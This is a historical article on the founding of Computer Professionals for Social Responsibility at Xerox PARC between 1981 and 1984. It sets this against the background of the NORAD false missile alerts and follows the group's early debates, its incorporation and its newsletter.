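# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility: founding at Xerox PARC and early organization, 1981–1984

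## Computers, missile warning and antiwar organizing before 1981

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American organization of computer scientists who opposed the growing reliance on computers in nuclear weapon systems. It began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, took its name in 1982 and dissolved in 2013. Its founders feared nuclear war and had professional reasons to distrust the computers. In the two years before the list began, American warning computers had several times falsely reported Soviet missile attacks, though it is less certain whether these alerts prompted the founding.

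### How a warning reached the commanders

A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast took less. In that time the military had to detect the launch, decide whether it was real and send orders. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, did most of the analysis.

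After the alerts of June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater described the missile warning system for the Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Computers analyzed the data, and communication links carried the results to four command posts: NORAD's, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) post in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

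The main protection against error was having two kinds of sensor. Some natural phenomena look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but they do not also appear on radar as objects in flight. The satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts, so officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon could also check what NORAD's computers sent them against the sensor data. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD.

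When the data looked ambiguous, the duty officers conferred. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level, and 78 more to evaluate possible threats to North America. The next level, the threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. The last level, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

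NORAD's computers were a known weak point before their problems made the news. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the 427M system. The system was then five years behind schedule. GAO blamed the delay on divided management and on a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs that NORAD must use the military's standard command computers. Those machines had too little capacity, and their standard software was poorly suited to real-time work, so programmers had to write more complicated code to get answers in time.

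### Launch on warning

How much a false alert matters depends on how a country plans to respond to it. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, defined launch on warning as firing retaliatory missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has detonated. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate only after confirming that it took place. Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did this work with CPSR, so his paper is partly advocacy, but it also gives the other side's reasons.

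By the late 1970s, missiles had become accurate enough that both superpowers worried about losing their land-based missiles in their silos. A country that launched on warning would fire those missiles before the incoming warheads reached them. The possibility of such a launch could also help deter an attack. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command testified that the United States must keep the option because an enemy could never be sure that it would not be used.

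Launching missiles on warning of an attack makes the decision depend on sensors and computers. A bomber crew that starts its engines on a false alarm can shut them down, but a missile fired on a false alarm may start a war. The physicist Richard Garwin thought engineers could manage the risk. He proposed launching perhaps fifty missiles unarmed, with a coded command to arm them in flight, and calculated that random noise would almost never produce a valid launch code. Borning replied that the calculation left out nearly everything else that could go wrong. Garwin's plan relied on satellites without the radar cross-check, and Soviet observers would see fifty missiles coming without knowing they were unarmed. The events of 1979 and 1980 support Borning on this point, because the errors were in the warnings rather than the launch codes, and even an authentic launch order would have relied on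 those warnings.

Accounts differed on how far American plans depended on launch on warning. Officials described it as an option, but Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, later testified that the United States relied on it heavily because it had little confidence that its forces could absorb a first strike and still respond.

### The test data of November 9, 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, screens at Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie showed a massive Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memorandum for President Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The staff could not immediately tell that the data were false and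 began the procedures for a mass raid, while an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

Direct lines from the sensors revealed the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and showed nothing that matched the missiles on NORAD's screen. Brown told Carter that the conference took less than six minutes to judge the threat false.

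By then ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defense secretary aboard. Brown stressed that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no US nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data passed into the live warning display by a route nobody fully explained. NORAD's commander later conceded that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The U.S. Space Force describes the test as a simulated world war meant for an off-line backup system. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape,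 and Borning was still repeating a version of that story in 1987.

Accounts of the day also conflict on other points. In another posting, the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400 and says NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, and Brown was writing to reassure the president. The former White House aide Robert Gates told a famous story in which William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 missiles. But the alert that day began around 9 a.m. Gates may have confused it with the alert of June 3, 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. and whose conference call Odom monitored.

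The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter on November 14 that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." The Pentagon barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without advance warning to all concerned. NORAD then built a separate $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs so that programmers no longer had to test software on the missile-warning computers.

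### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next failure had a different cause and first appeared on May 28, 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody took any other action.

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, to 200 according to Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the screens were clear. Within two minutes SAC nevertheless ordered its alert crews, about 100 B-52 crews by Borning's count, to go to their aircraft and start the engines. This was standard practice even with doubtful data, because bombers on the ground would be easy targets.

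SAC's display then went blank, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Six minutes after the first false report, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and its duty officer convened a missile display conference. Soon the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

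By this time, Hart and Goldwater found, every command post believed that the data were false. The Pentagon officer still raised the conference to a threat assessment, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This also triggered the routine precautions for a threat assessment, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

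SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first report, about as long as a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. Borning writes that the officers canceled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, but he may have been referring only to their final conference.

The officers had concluded that the attack was not real because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts.

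NORAD kept its system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred at 3:38 p.m. on June 6. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and crews again started their engines. Programmers had changed the software after June 3 to catch a repeat of the error, but the change did not work. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes. GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but this looks like a mistake. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that officers kept the response below that level, and Brown's report and Hart and Goldwater's list agree.

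Investigators traced all three incidents to a single 46-cent chip. The chip was in a small computer that put NORAD's results into message form and sent them to the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format it would use for a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of those zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data came by another path, so the officers in Cheyenne Mountain could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts.

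The system's design was part of the problem, along with the chip. Borning pointed out that the system applied none of the standard error-detection techniques to these messages, and GAO also blamed insufficient software checks. Most of the repairs dealt with the design. NORAD switched to a backup computer, added error checking, gave the test messages a format that nobody could mistake for an attack, and installed a display of what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

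Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly at every stage. Borning agreed. But the senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognized the error on June 3, and they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a true one, and he told Carter that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers.

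Borning objected that this reassurance applied only in calm periods. In a crisis, officers would be slower to blame the computer, and Soviet commanders who saw American bombers preparing might raise their own alert in response. A Pentagon spokesman, asked about that danger in 1980, said he would "duck that question." Launch on warning makes the problem worse because it removes the minutes in which officers compared screens and telephoned each other.

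### Military money, earlier protest and PARC

Computer scientists could explain these failures better than almost anyone, but the military paid for much of their field. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, describes military funding as dominant in American computer science and electrical engineering. The region around PARC had also grown on military money. At one time the military bought about half of the area's silicon chips. Venture capital arrived in the 1970s, but the missile builder Lockheed still employed 24,000 people on its local campus through the 1980s, nearly twice as many as Intel.

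Computer People for Peace, a New York group active from 1968 to 1974, came out of the movement against the Vietnam War and also campaigned against corporate racism and the use of computers for social control. It had at most 200 members. According to *Computer People for Peace*, an online collection of its newsletters, the group was first called Computer Professionals for Peace and changed its name in October 1970 because members felt that the word "Professionals" "smacked of elitism." CPSR later used that word in its own name, although some of its members counted the older group as an early influence.

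Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) was a doctors' group against nuclear war, dating from the 1960s and organized in local chapters. Its members spoke as medical experts. CPSR took PSR as a model.

Researchers knew PARC as a place to do advanced computing without pressure to apply for money from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, because Xerox funded the work. But PARC was far from independent of the agency. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) recounts that Robert Taylor, who recruited many of PARC's first computer researchers, had earlier run the agency's computing office, and that PARC had a machine on the ARPAnet, the agency's computer network.

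People at the laboratory had unusual freedom to start projects. Managers did not assign them, so a researcher with an idea had to talk colleagues into joining, which the staff called "Tom Sawyering." By the end of 1976, 200 Altos, the personal computers that PARC had designed, were in daily use, and the laboratory's Ethernet cable could link them. Staff could send electronic mail for colleagues to read when it suited them, and could reach a whole group through a mailing list. Early members told Finn and DuPont that when some of the staff began to use such a list to talk about nuclear war, PARC's management neither supported the activity nor threatened anyone over it.

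## The October 1981 message and the discussion list at PARC

In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, a hardware designer in PARC's computer science laboratory, sent an electronic message to colleagues across the center about the danger of nuclear war. In *Computing in the Middle Ages* (2002), Ornstein recounts that he described his concerns and announced a new discussion group on the network. In a looser version in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), he remembered telling people that he was worried and asking what they thought. After the replies came in, those who agreed began talking together. Finn and DuPont, drawing on a 1994 interview with Ornstein and his wife, Laura Gould, write that he joined other PARC researchers in forming a mailing list. None of these accounts quotes the message, so it is unclear whether Ornstein set up the list before he wrote or whether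 it grew out of the response.

By October 1982 the list had the address "Antiwar.pa", with a standard Xerox ending. The company sorted its mailboxes into registries, mostly by site, and according to Xerox's internal *Whole Alto World Newsletter*, anyone writing to a person in another registry had to add a period and that registry's name. *Voice Project Activity Report* (Ornstein, 1982), a memo about adding recorded speech to office computers, gives Ornstein's address as "ornstein.PA". The Antiwar list therefore ran on the same mail system that the staff used for their research.

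### Reactions at PARC

Ornstein told the Computer History Museum that sending the message took some nerve, because his colleagues never discussed politics at work. They did argue about technical work. Speakers at the computer science laboratory's meetings faced brutal questioning, and Ornstein remembered a colleague shouting "Bullshit!" at one who was floundering.

Replies came almost at once. Some people shared Ornstein's fears, and others answered that the country had to be strong. Many objected to his raising the subject at work, whatever their views on nuclear weapons. Ornstein gave no numbers, and he was describing his critics from memory 34 years later.

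The evidence that management stayed neutral is thin. Finn and DuPont attribute the claim to early members in general, but they cite only a 2018 interview with Brian Cantwell Smith, who was active in the group from early on. The claim is still plausible. Ornstein wrote in his memoir that most of the laboratory's researchers had several good job offers at any given time, which would have made them awkward to discipline. They were also asking nothing of Xerox. Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR avoided direct retaliation partly because its members presented their activism as a moral choice rather than a labor dispute.

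Other activists in the area had less protection. Silicon Valley chip manufacturers fired union organizers in the 1970s and early 1980s. Engineers on defense contracts risked losing their security clearances if they belonged to the Technology and Society Committee, a local group that wanted to turn the valley's military economy to more useful work.

### From the list to regular meetings

The people on the list were soon meeting regularly. Graduate students and researchers from Stanford came, along with others from the computer industry and local activists, whom Finn and DuPont do not name. Their description of the meetings relies on a 1982 account by Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, written much closer to the events than Ornstein's recollections. Winograd wrote that the group discussed what computer professionals could do to "contribute to the movement for nuclear disarmament."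 That question was more practical than the one Ornstein remembered putting to his colleagues, and more specific to their profession.

Sources differ on when the Stanford researchers joined. Stanford University Libraries' archive guide, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*, describes the October 1981 group as already made up of computer scientists from both PARC and Stanford. Finn and DuPont write that the Stanford researchers joined a discussion that PARC staff had begun. Their account fits better with Ornstein's memory of sending the message only within PARC.

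Ornstein also said in 2015, wrongly, that there was no outside network at the time. PARC had a machine on the ARPAnet, a network he had helped build. Stanford researchers could perhaps have taken part by electronic mail as well as in person, but none of these accounts mentions it.

### The people in the first group

Ornstein turned 51 the month he sent the message and had spent much of his career on military projects. He had trained in geology and was working for an oil company when a friend taught him to program. In the mid-1950s he joined Lincoln Laboratory, a defense laboratory run by MIT, to work on SAGE, the Air Force's computerized system for tracking aircraft and directing air defense.

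Ornstein worked on the part of SAGE called cross-telling. When an aircraft crossed from one sector of the country into the next, the first sector's computer had to send the second enough information to take over the tracking. Ornstein wrote the specifications for those exchanges, which traveled over lines carrying about a thousand bits per second. He told the Computer History Museum that he had found the assignment absurd, since he knew nothing about air defense. The prototype computer's program had some 100,000 instructions, and people found it almost inconceivable that a program so large could work.

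So Ornstein knew from experience how much an air-defense system depends on messages between its centers. The false alerts of June 1980 began with a fault in equipment that sent such messages, but he did not mention the alerts when he explained how CPSR began.

Lincoln later moved much of the air-defense work to a new corporation, MITRE, and Ornstein declined to go with it. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Severo Ornstein* (1990), he said he preferred research to building the air-defense system. In 2015 he gave a more political reason, saying he did not want to become a civilian employee of the Air Force. Both may be true, but he continued military work at Lincoln, joining a group studying how to track missiles re-entering the atmosphere. He left that field when he joined the team designing the LINC, a small computer for biomedical laboratories, and said he was very happy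 to go.

In 1967 he moved to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he became the principal hardware designer of the machines that connected each site to the ARPAnet. When the Defense Department requested proposals for the network, he had thought that BBN could build it but could not see why anyone would want it. He gradually changed his mind, mainly because of electronic mail.

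The Charles Babbage Institute interviewer asked whether working under military contracts had troubled him. He said it had, but the network "seemed to me to be benign enough." He thought the agency had spent its money well in those years, but he disliked that scientific research needed a military purpose to get funded and would have preferred a civilian science agency to fund it. He had also opposed the Vietnam War from the start. His unease about the military was therefore decades old by 1981, though it had not stopped him from taking the agency's money. Xerox paid his salary at PARC, which he joined in 1976.

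Laura Gould was a computer scientist and teacher who worked on computers in education. She and Ornstein had been together since 1972 and had both worked at BBN and then at PARC, in separate laboratories. At PARC, she joined Alan Kay's group. Ornstein wrote in his memoir that building and running CPSR preoccupied them both for several years. He said little about what she did on her own in the first months, so her share of the early work is hard to separate from his.

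In 1980, Lucy Suchman was a newly arrived research intern at PARC and a doctoral student in anthropology at Berkeley who had barely begun to plan her thesis, she recalls in *A Sociotechnical Exchange, Redux* (2021). By 1982, according to Finn and DuPont, she was often leading the group's internal discussions. One subject was whether members should oppose the military use of computers because it was wrong or because the systems would not work.

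Smith, a computer scientist who became CPSR's first president, strongly favored technical arguments, especially about the limits of what computers could do. This made sense because the members could speak as experts on reliability. But an objection based only on a weapon's unreliability would no longer apply if engineers made it reliable, and some members thought these weapons were wrong regardless.

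Winograd brought campaign experience from Computer People for Peace, an older antiwar group. His membership in it directly links that group to CPSR. Ornstein had already known him in Boston.

### Why the group began

Ornstein explained his motives at least three times in print or in recorded interviews, and the details changed. In 1990 he told the Charles Babbage Institute that people he did not name had done a great deal of "sabre-rattling" around 1980 and 1981 and did not understand what they were talking about. He was afraid that they would kill him, his children and his grandchildren.

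In the 2002 memoir, Ornstein wrote that Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 had made him fear for his life, because the new president did not seem to understand what nuclear weapons would do. Soviet leaders struck him as equally unaware. He wrote that he sent the October message in response to "increasingly irresponsible statements" by Alexander Haig, whom he called the Secretary of Defense. Haig was Secretary of State, and Caspar Weinberger was Secretary of Defense. Ornstein did not identify the statements.

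One of the Computer History Museum interviewers, Bruce Damer, also mentioned Haig, but Damer had read the memoir. Ornstein's answer was about Reagan and saber-rattling on both sides, so the interview is not independent evidence that Haig prompted the message. The only evidence is the passage in the memoir, which Ornstein wrote two decades later, when he misremembered which office Haig had held. The mistake is small, and Haig may well have been on Ornstein's mind. It is better supported that Ornstein thought careless leaders might start a nuclear war, because that explanation appears in all three accounts.

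The NORAD alerts do not appear in any of the three, or in the documents of 1981 and 1982 that Finn and DuPont quote. The closest wording comes from an advertisement that CPSR prepared for the *San Jose Mercury News* in 1982, which warned that computer failure or human error, "singly or in combination, could accidentally trigger a nuclear war." This fairly describes what people feared after the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, and the writers probably had those incidents in mind. But the quoted passage does not name them, and it dates from months after the list began.

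The timing also makes it less likely that the alerts were the immediate cause. Ornstein wrote 16 months after the last of the June 1980 incidents and nine months after Reagan took office. If the alerts had prompted him to act, he would probably have written in the summer of 1980. They could still have made him and his colleagues more ready to believe that a war might start by accident.

Computers became important when the group had to decide whether to organize. Ornstein told the Charles Babbage Institute that he had been reluctant to form another organization because he expected overhead and wasted effort. Others persuaded him that computing was tied closely enough to the arms race to justify one. He also came to think that the public saw computer people as wizards, much as it saw doctors and priests, and might listen to them when it would not listen to a shoe salesman. If he remembered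 the sequence correctly, the group started from a general fear of nuclear war, and the argument about computers then gave its members a reason to speak as a group.

The Defense Department's research agency launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, the same year Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, so neither program existed when Ornstein wrote to his colleagues in 1981. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, which appeared when CPSR closed in 2013, is therefore wrong to say that the organization began in 1981 to question the computerization of war through the first program and, soon afterward, the second. Both later became major targets of CPSR's criticism, which probably explains the mistake.

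### The starting date

Some short biographies of Ornstein say that he helped start CPSR in 1980. His own remark about the mood of "1980 - 1981" may have encouraged this, but he was describing when he became worried, not when he acted. The memoir, the Stanford University Libraries guide and Finn and DuPont all date the start of the discussion to 1981, and the first two specify October. The memoir's account of the cause also rules out 1980, because Reagan did not win the presidency until November of that year and Haig became Secretary of State only in January 1981.

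Stanford's catalogs could also mislead a reader about when CPSR began. The guide to one collection of its papers gives the range 1980–2007, and the Department of Special Collections and University Archives' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records* covers 1980–2004. But archivists date a collection by its oldest item, and members could easily have kept articles or letters from before the group existed.

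## From discussion list to incorporated organization, 1982–1983

### The name and the General Statement

In the summer of 1982, after months of discussion by email and in person, the group met in Palo Alto and chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The last three words matched those of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that its members admired. High Technology Professionals for Peace, a Boston group that looked for jobs for engineers outside defense contracting, had put its cause in its name. CPSR's vaguer name, which did not refer to war or peace, left it room to take up other subjects later.

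The meeting is hard to date more exactly. Finn and DuPont list a July 2 email from Lucy Suchman under the title "CPSR report (very long message)", which would mean the group had its name by then. But they give the same title to an October message from Brian Cantwell Smith, so one of the two entries may be a mistake. Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould spent a month of that summer climbing in British Columbia and may have missed the meeting.

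The group also needed a short description of itself, so members argued over successive drafts of a General Statement at their meetings. CPSR printed the final version in its annual reports until the mid-1980s. The statement calls CPSR an alliance of computer professionals concerned about the effect of computer technology on society. In it, members said they were "particularly alarmed" by the growing role of computers in the threat of nuclear war, and they deplored the use of their knowledge and skills to build weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril."

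Finn and DuPont describe earlier versions as "slightly more alarmist" but do not quote them or explain the change. The tone probably changed more than the position, since the later text still uses strong language such as "alarmed," "deplore" and "common peril." The statement may have been toned down to make it easier to show to colleagues who depended on military grants, but this is a guess.

When CPSR took up privacy and civil liberties in its newsletter in 1986, it told readers that these concerns had always been part of its charter. The broad opening sentence from 1982 allows that reading, although the members had plainly come together over nuclear war.

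### Smith's report and the newspaper advertisement

On October 6, 1982, a year after Ornstein's first message, Smith sent the Antiwar list his very long report, including the General Statement for "folks who are curious about" CPSR. The organization had a name by then but still communicated with supporters through Xerox's mail system. Finn and DuPont also cite this report as the source of the more alarmist wording, so either the members were still revising the statement in October or Smith had sent an old draft along with the new one.

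They also cite the same report for an advertisement that CPSR prepared for the *San Jose Mercury News*, Silicon Valley's daily newspaper. They call the advertisement an early public statement of the group's moral agenda but do not say whether the paper printed it.

In the passages that survive in quotation, the General Statement is about what computer professionals were helping to build and does not call the machines unreliable. The advertisement instead warned that failures could start a war by accident. This claim was cautious because it required only that such an accident be possible. The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had not shown that a false warning would lead to a launch, and that question required the members to judge how officers and presidents would behave rather than how computers worked.

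### Wrong, or unworkable?

The two texts reflected the group's argument over whether to object to military computing on moral grounds or only on technical ones. Finn and DuPont credit Suchman with raising the question but do not say that she took the moral side. Their source for Smith's preference for technical arguments is a paper published in a 1993 collection, which is better evidence of his later views than of what he told the group in 1982.

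The moral case rests on three claims. A nuclear war would kill so many people that no political aim could justify it. The new weapon systems made the country less safe, a claim included in the General Statement. People who lend their skills to a weapon share responsibility for what it does. If all three claims are true, computer scientists should refuse the work and oppose the systems, however well the software works.

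Better engineering cannot answer that argument, but a computer scientist has no special authority to make it. Ornstein's critics at PARC had disputed the step about safety from the first day. Whether a larger arsenal deters an enemy or provokes one is a question of strategy and politics, which experience in computing does not settle. Because their profession built the systems, the members had some standing and a reason to examine their own work, but the public had no particular reason to accept their view of the Soviet Union.

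The technical argument draws on what members knew from their work. Large programs contain undiscovered mistakes, and designers cannot foresee every situation a program will face. Ordinary software improves because people use it and report what breaks. Nobody can test a nuclear warning or command system in an actual nuclear war, so nobody can be confident that it will work correctly the first time it is needed. The conclusion is that no one should depend on the computer for the decision, since one error could be catastrophic. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made much the same argument in a 1984 article on strategic computing.

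That conclusion also rests on a moral premise, that it is wrong to run such a risk, but a general or a missile designer could accept it. The great advantage of the technical approach was that people could agree with CPSR about the computers without agreeing about disarmament. Members told Finn and DuPont that they seldom discussed party politics, and the organization never required a common ideology.

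The best example of an ally won this way was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria who sat on an advisory panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to the use of computers in nuclear weapons research, but he resigned from the panel in 1985 because he had concluded that the program could not reach its goals. He explained his reasons in a series of reports that CPSR circulated, and which would have been much less useful to a purely moral campaign.

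Technical criticism was also more believable because it went against the critics' own financial interests. Some members lost opportunities in a field that depended on military money.

The obvious weakness of objecting to a particular fault is that engineers can fix it. NORAD's repairs after June 1980 would have answered anyone who had objected only to that fault. Smith's emphasis on limits partly addressed this weakness. If nobody can anticipate every situation or test the system in real use, repairing one fault doesn't solve the larger problem. But the argument then depends on how much reliability is enough, and a program's supporters can always reply that the next version will be good enough.

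A more serious difficulty is that the technical case is narrow. The unreliability of computers is a strong argument against launch on warning and against any plan to let computers make decisions in a crisis, but a much weaker one against a launch that a president orders after careful thought. The argument could help reduce the risk of an accidental launch and still leave every warhead in place, which fell well short of the disarmament the group had first discussed.

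Suchman and John Larson explained CPSR's approach in the first issue of its newsletter, in the summer of 1983. At local meetings, members could study the history and politics of the arms race and discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare," but in public they were to comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapon systems and strategy. This was a sensible compromise because it used the members' authority where they had some, without requiring them to pretend among themselves that reliability was their only worry.

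It also set a standard that some founders still applied after the Cold War emergency had passed. In 1991, when CPSR was turning to civil liberties on computer networks, Ornstein wrote that he could not see how its expertise qualified it to work on most of the underlying problems. Winograd similarly complained that lawyers were producing most of the work and that their arguments were legal and social. Finn and DuPont are more critical of the standard itself. They argue that by presenting its members as the professionals who knew best, the early CPSR started down a path toward technocracy, in which experts expect to guide political decisions. But in 1982 the members were mostly claiming to know less than the Pentagon said it knew, and Finn and DuPont's judgment draws heavily on the 1990s, when CPSR lobbied in Washington.

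### The doctors' example

Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) opposed nuclear war as doctors, and the public did not seem to think less of them as doctors for it. Finn and DuPont describe PSR as CPSR's model of "how to be a professional while holding a moral position." CPSR also copied PSR's chapter structure. When the Computer History Museum asked Ornstein in 2015 how much the group had looked to the physicians, he answered "quite a lot," though he thought copying the structure may have been a mistake.

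On August 23, 1982, Ron Nowicki, Jackie Keane and two others, recorded only by the surnames Trigoboff and Kliszewski, talked about why PSR was effective. They also asked whether technical expertise alone could serve political ends at all. Their conclusions are unknown. Finn and DuPont mention the exchange only in a note, where they cite an email that Winograd sent to Gould on July 1, seven weeks before the discussion. The citation must be wrong in some detail, but the exchange fits the debate the group was having that summer.

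The comparison with doctors is limited because the two groups had different expertise. Doctors knew what a nuclear war would do to people, including burns, radiation sickness and the loss of hospitals. That knowledge would hold even if the missiles worked perfectly, so their technical argument supported their moral one. Computer scientists knew about one way a war might start, through computer failure, and their evidence grew weaker as the machines improved.

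PSR showed that a professional group could have an openly political purpose and still limit its public claims to what its members understood. CPSR adopted the same rule, which suited the legal form it chose next.

### Incorporation and the rules for a nonprofit

Published dates for CPSR's creation differ because it was founded in stages. Stanford University Libraries and Ornstein's memoir both put its formation in 1982, the year it took its name. CPSR incorporated in 1983, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019). Finn and DuPont narrow this to early 1983, when the group registered as a nonprofit and set up offices in Palo Alto.

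Members had started looking into the rules before that. On November 24, 1982, Suchman sent an email about a meeting with Paul Valentine, whose name also appears on the guidance for members that CPSR published in 1984. Under that guidance, CPSR's main work had to be educational, and it could not introduce specific legislation or lobby for it. Members could explain to an audience how a warning system might fail, publish an analysis of a Pentagon plan or debate its supporters, but they could not campaign in CPSR's name for a bill to cancel a Pentagon program.

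The guidelines, at least as Finn and DuPont summarize them, were stricter than the law. Federal tax law allows an educational charity to do some lobbying if it is not a substantial part of the charity's work. CPSR later opened a Washington office whose director lobbied officials directly. For a new organization with few resources, a flat rule was easier to follow and less likely to endanger its tax-exempt status.

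The rules suited the kind of work Smith wanted, because explaining what computers can and cannot do is plainly education. People who saw themselves as experts informing the public gave up little by agreeing not to lobby. The rules did not settle the dispute between moral and technical arguments, since a nonprofit may call a weapon immoral.

### Officers, labor and money

Smith was the first president. Ornstein later recalled being chairman for quite a few years but did not say when he started. By the summer of 1983, Suchman and Larson were co-directors of the Palo Alto chapter, which set the national agenda in the early years. Gould and Ornstein did much of the work of keeping the organization going, though no title for her appears in these accounts.

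They were able to do it partly because of a mistake at Xerox. As the couple were leaving for British Columbia in the summer of 1982, PARC's personnel office phoned to say that a clerical error had left Ornstein out of an early retirement offer. On the drive north they decided that he should accept, and they called a real estate agent to put their house up for sale. When they came home, Ornstein writes, the office told him that he had not been eligible after all. But he had already made up his mind. He negotiated one more year at PARC and then retired, at about the time CPSR was becoming a legal organization.

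The couple had intended to live in Europe but stayed in the area and rented a place in the hills because, as Ornstein told the Computer History Museum, there was "nobody else to run" CPSR. He also said that nobody had paid him for any work since he left PARC, so he ran CPSR after that without pay. Having a volunteer who could work full time was very valuable because the group's other leaders had research jobs, but it also meant that CPSR depended heavily on two people.

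Ornstein recalled that he and Gould spent several years trying to put CPSR on "a stable financial footing." Foundations provided some of the early funding, and members paid dues, but the organization's finances never became very stable. By the end of the decade the foundation money had run out, and CPSR was in danger of being unable to pay its staff even though membership had reached its peak of about 3,100.

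## Newsletter, chapters and first public disputes, 1983–1984

### The newsletter

In its first two years, CPSR relied on meetings and Xerox's mail system, which left out most of the profession. In the summer of 1983, it began publishing *The CPSR Newsletter* about once a season. Finn and DuPont date the newsletter's start to early 1983, when the group registered as a nonprofit, but the earliest issue they cite has a summer date.

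Besides the article by Lucy Suchman and John Larson on what members should say in public, that issue carried a report by Laura Gould that the National Computer Conference, a major meeting in the field, had refused to give CPSR a booth. Her report is rare evidence from the time of what she did for CPSR on her own, since Ornstein's recollections mostly describe the two of them working together.

A booth would have helped CPSR reach programmers and engineers who had never heard of a discussion list at PARC. Finn and DuPont treat the refusal as a sign of the resistance members met in a profession dependent on military money. They may be right, but they do not give the organizers' reason, and a large industry conference might also have turned away a group because it had nothing to sell.

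The second issue carried a letter from Peter Hubbard, a member of the San Jose chapter, titled "What is our real focus?" Hubbard had noticed a drift away from "the nuclear issue" and asked the editors to define CPSR's purpose. Finn and DuPont also date this issue to the summer of 1983, but autumn seems more likely because the newsletter was seasonal. On either date, the letter appeared within months of an article that had tried to settle the question.

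It is unclear which activities bothered Hubbard. CPSR's name did not commit it to a particular subject, and its chapters chose their own projects, so members could easily have disagreed about its purpose even if no one had changed it. But CPSR did tend to take up new subjects, and Hubbard noticed this early. Gary Chapman, who became CPSR's executive director, recalled in 1987 that its work on civil liberties had begun by accident, when he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and good articles on that subject kept arriving. In 1991 Suchman wrote that people had alternately called CPSR's course "drift" and "development".

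In 1984 the newsletter turned to the military's role in computer research. Terry Winograd wrote the opening articles of the winter issue, on a new computing program that DARPA had proposed, and the spring issue, on whether computer scientists should take military money at all. Finn and DuPont write that the prospect of artificial intelligence in weapons raised difficult questions for members who had come out of the antiwar movement.

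### Chapters

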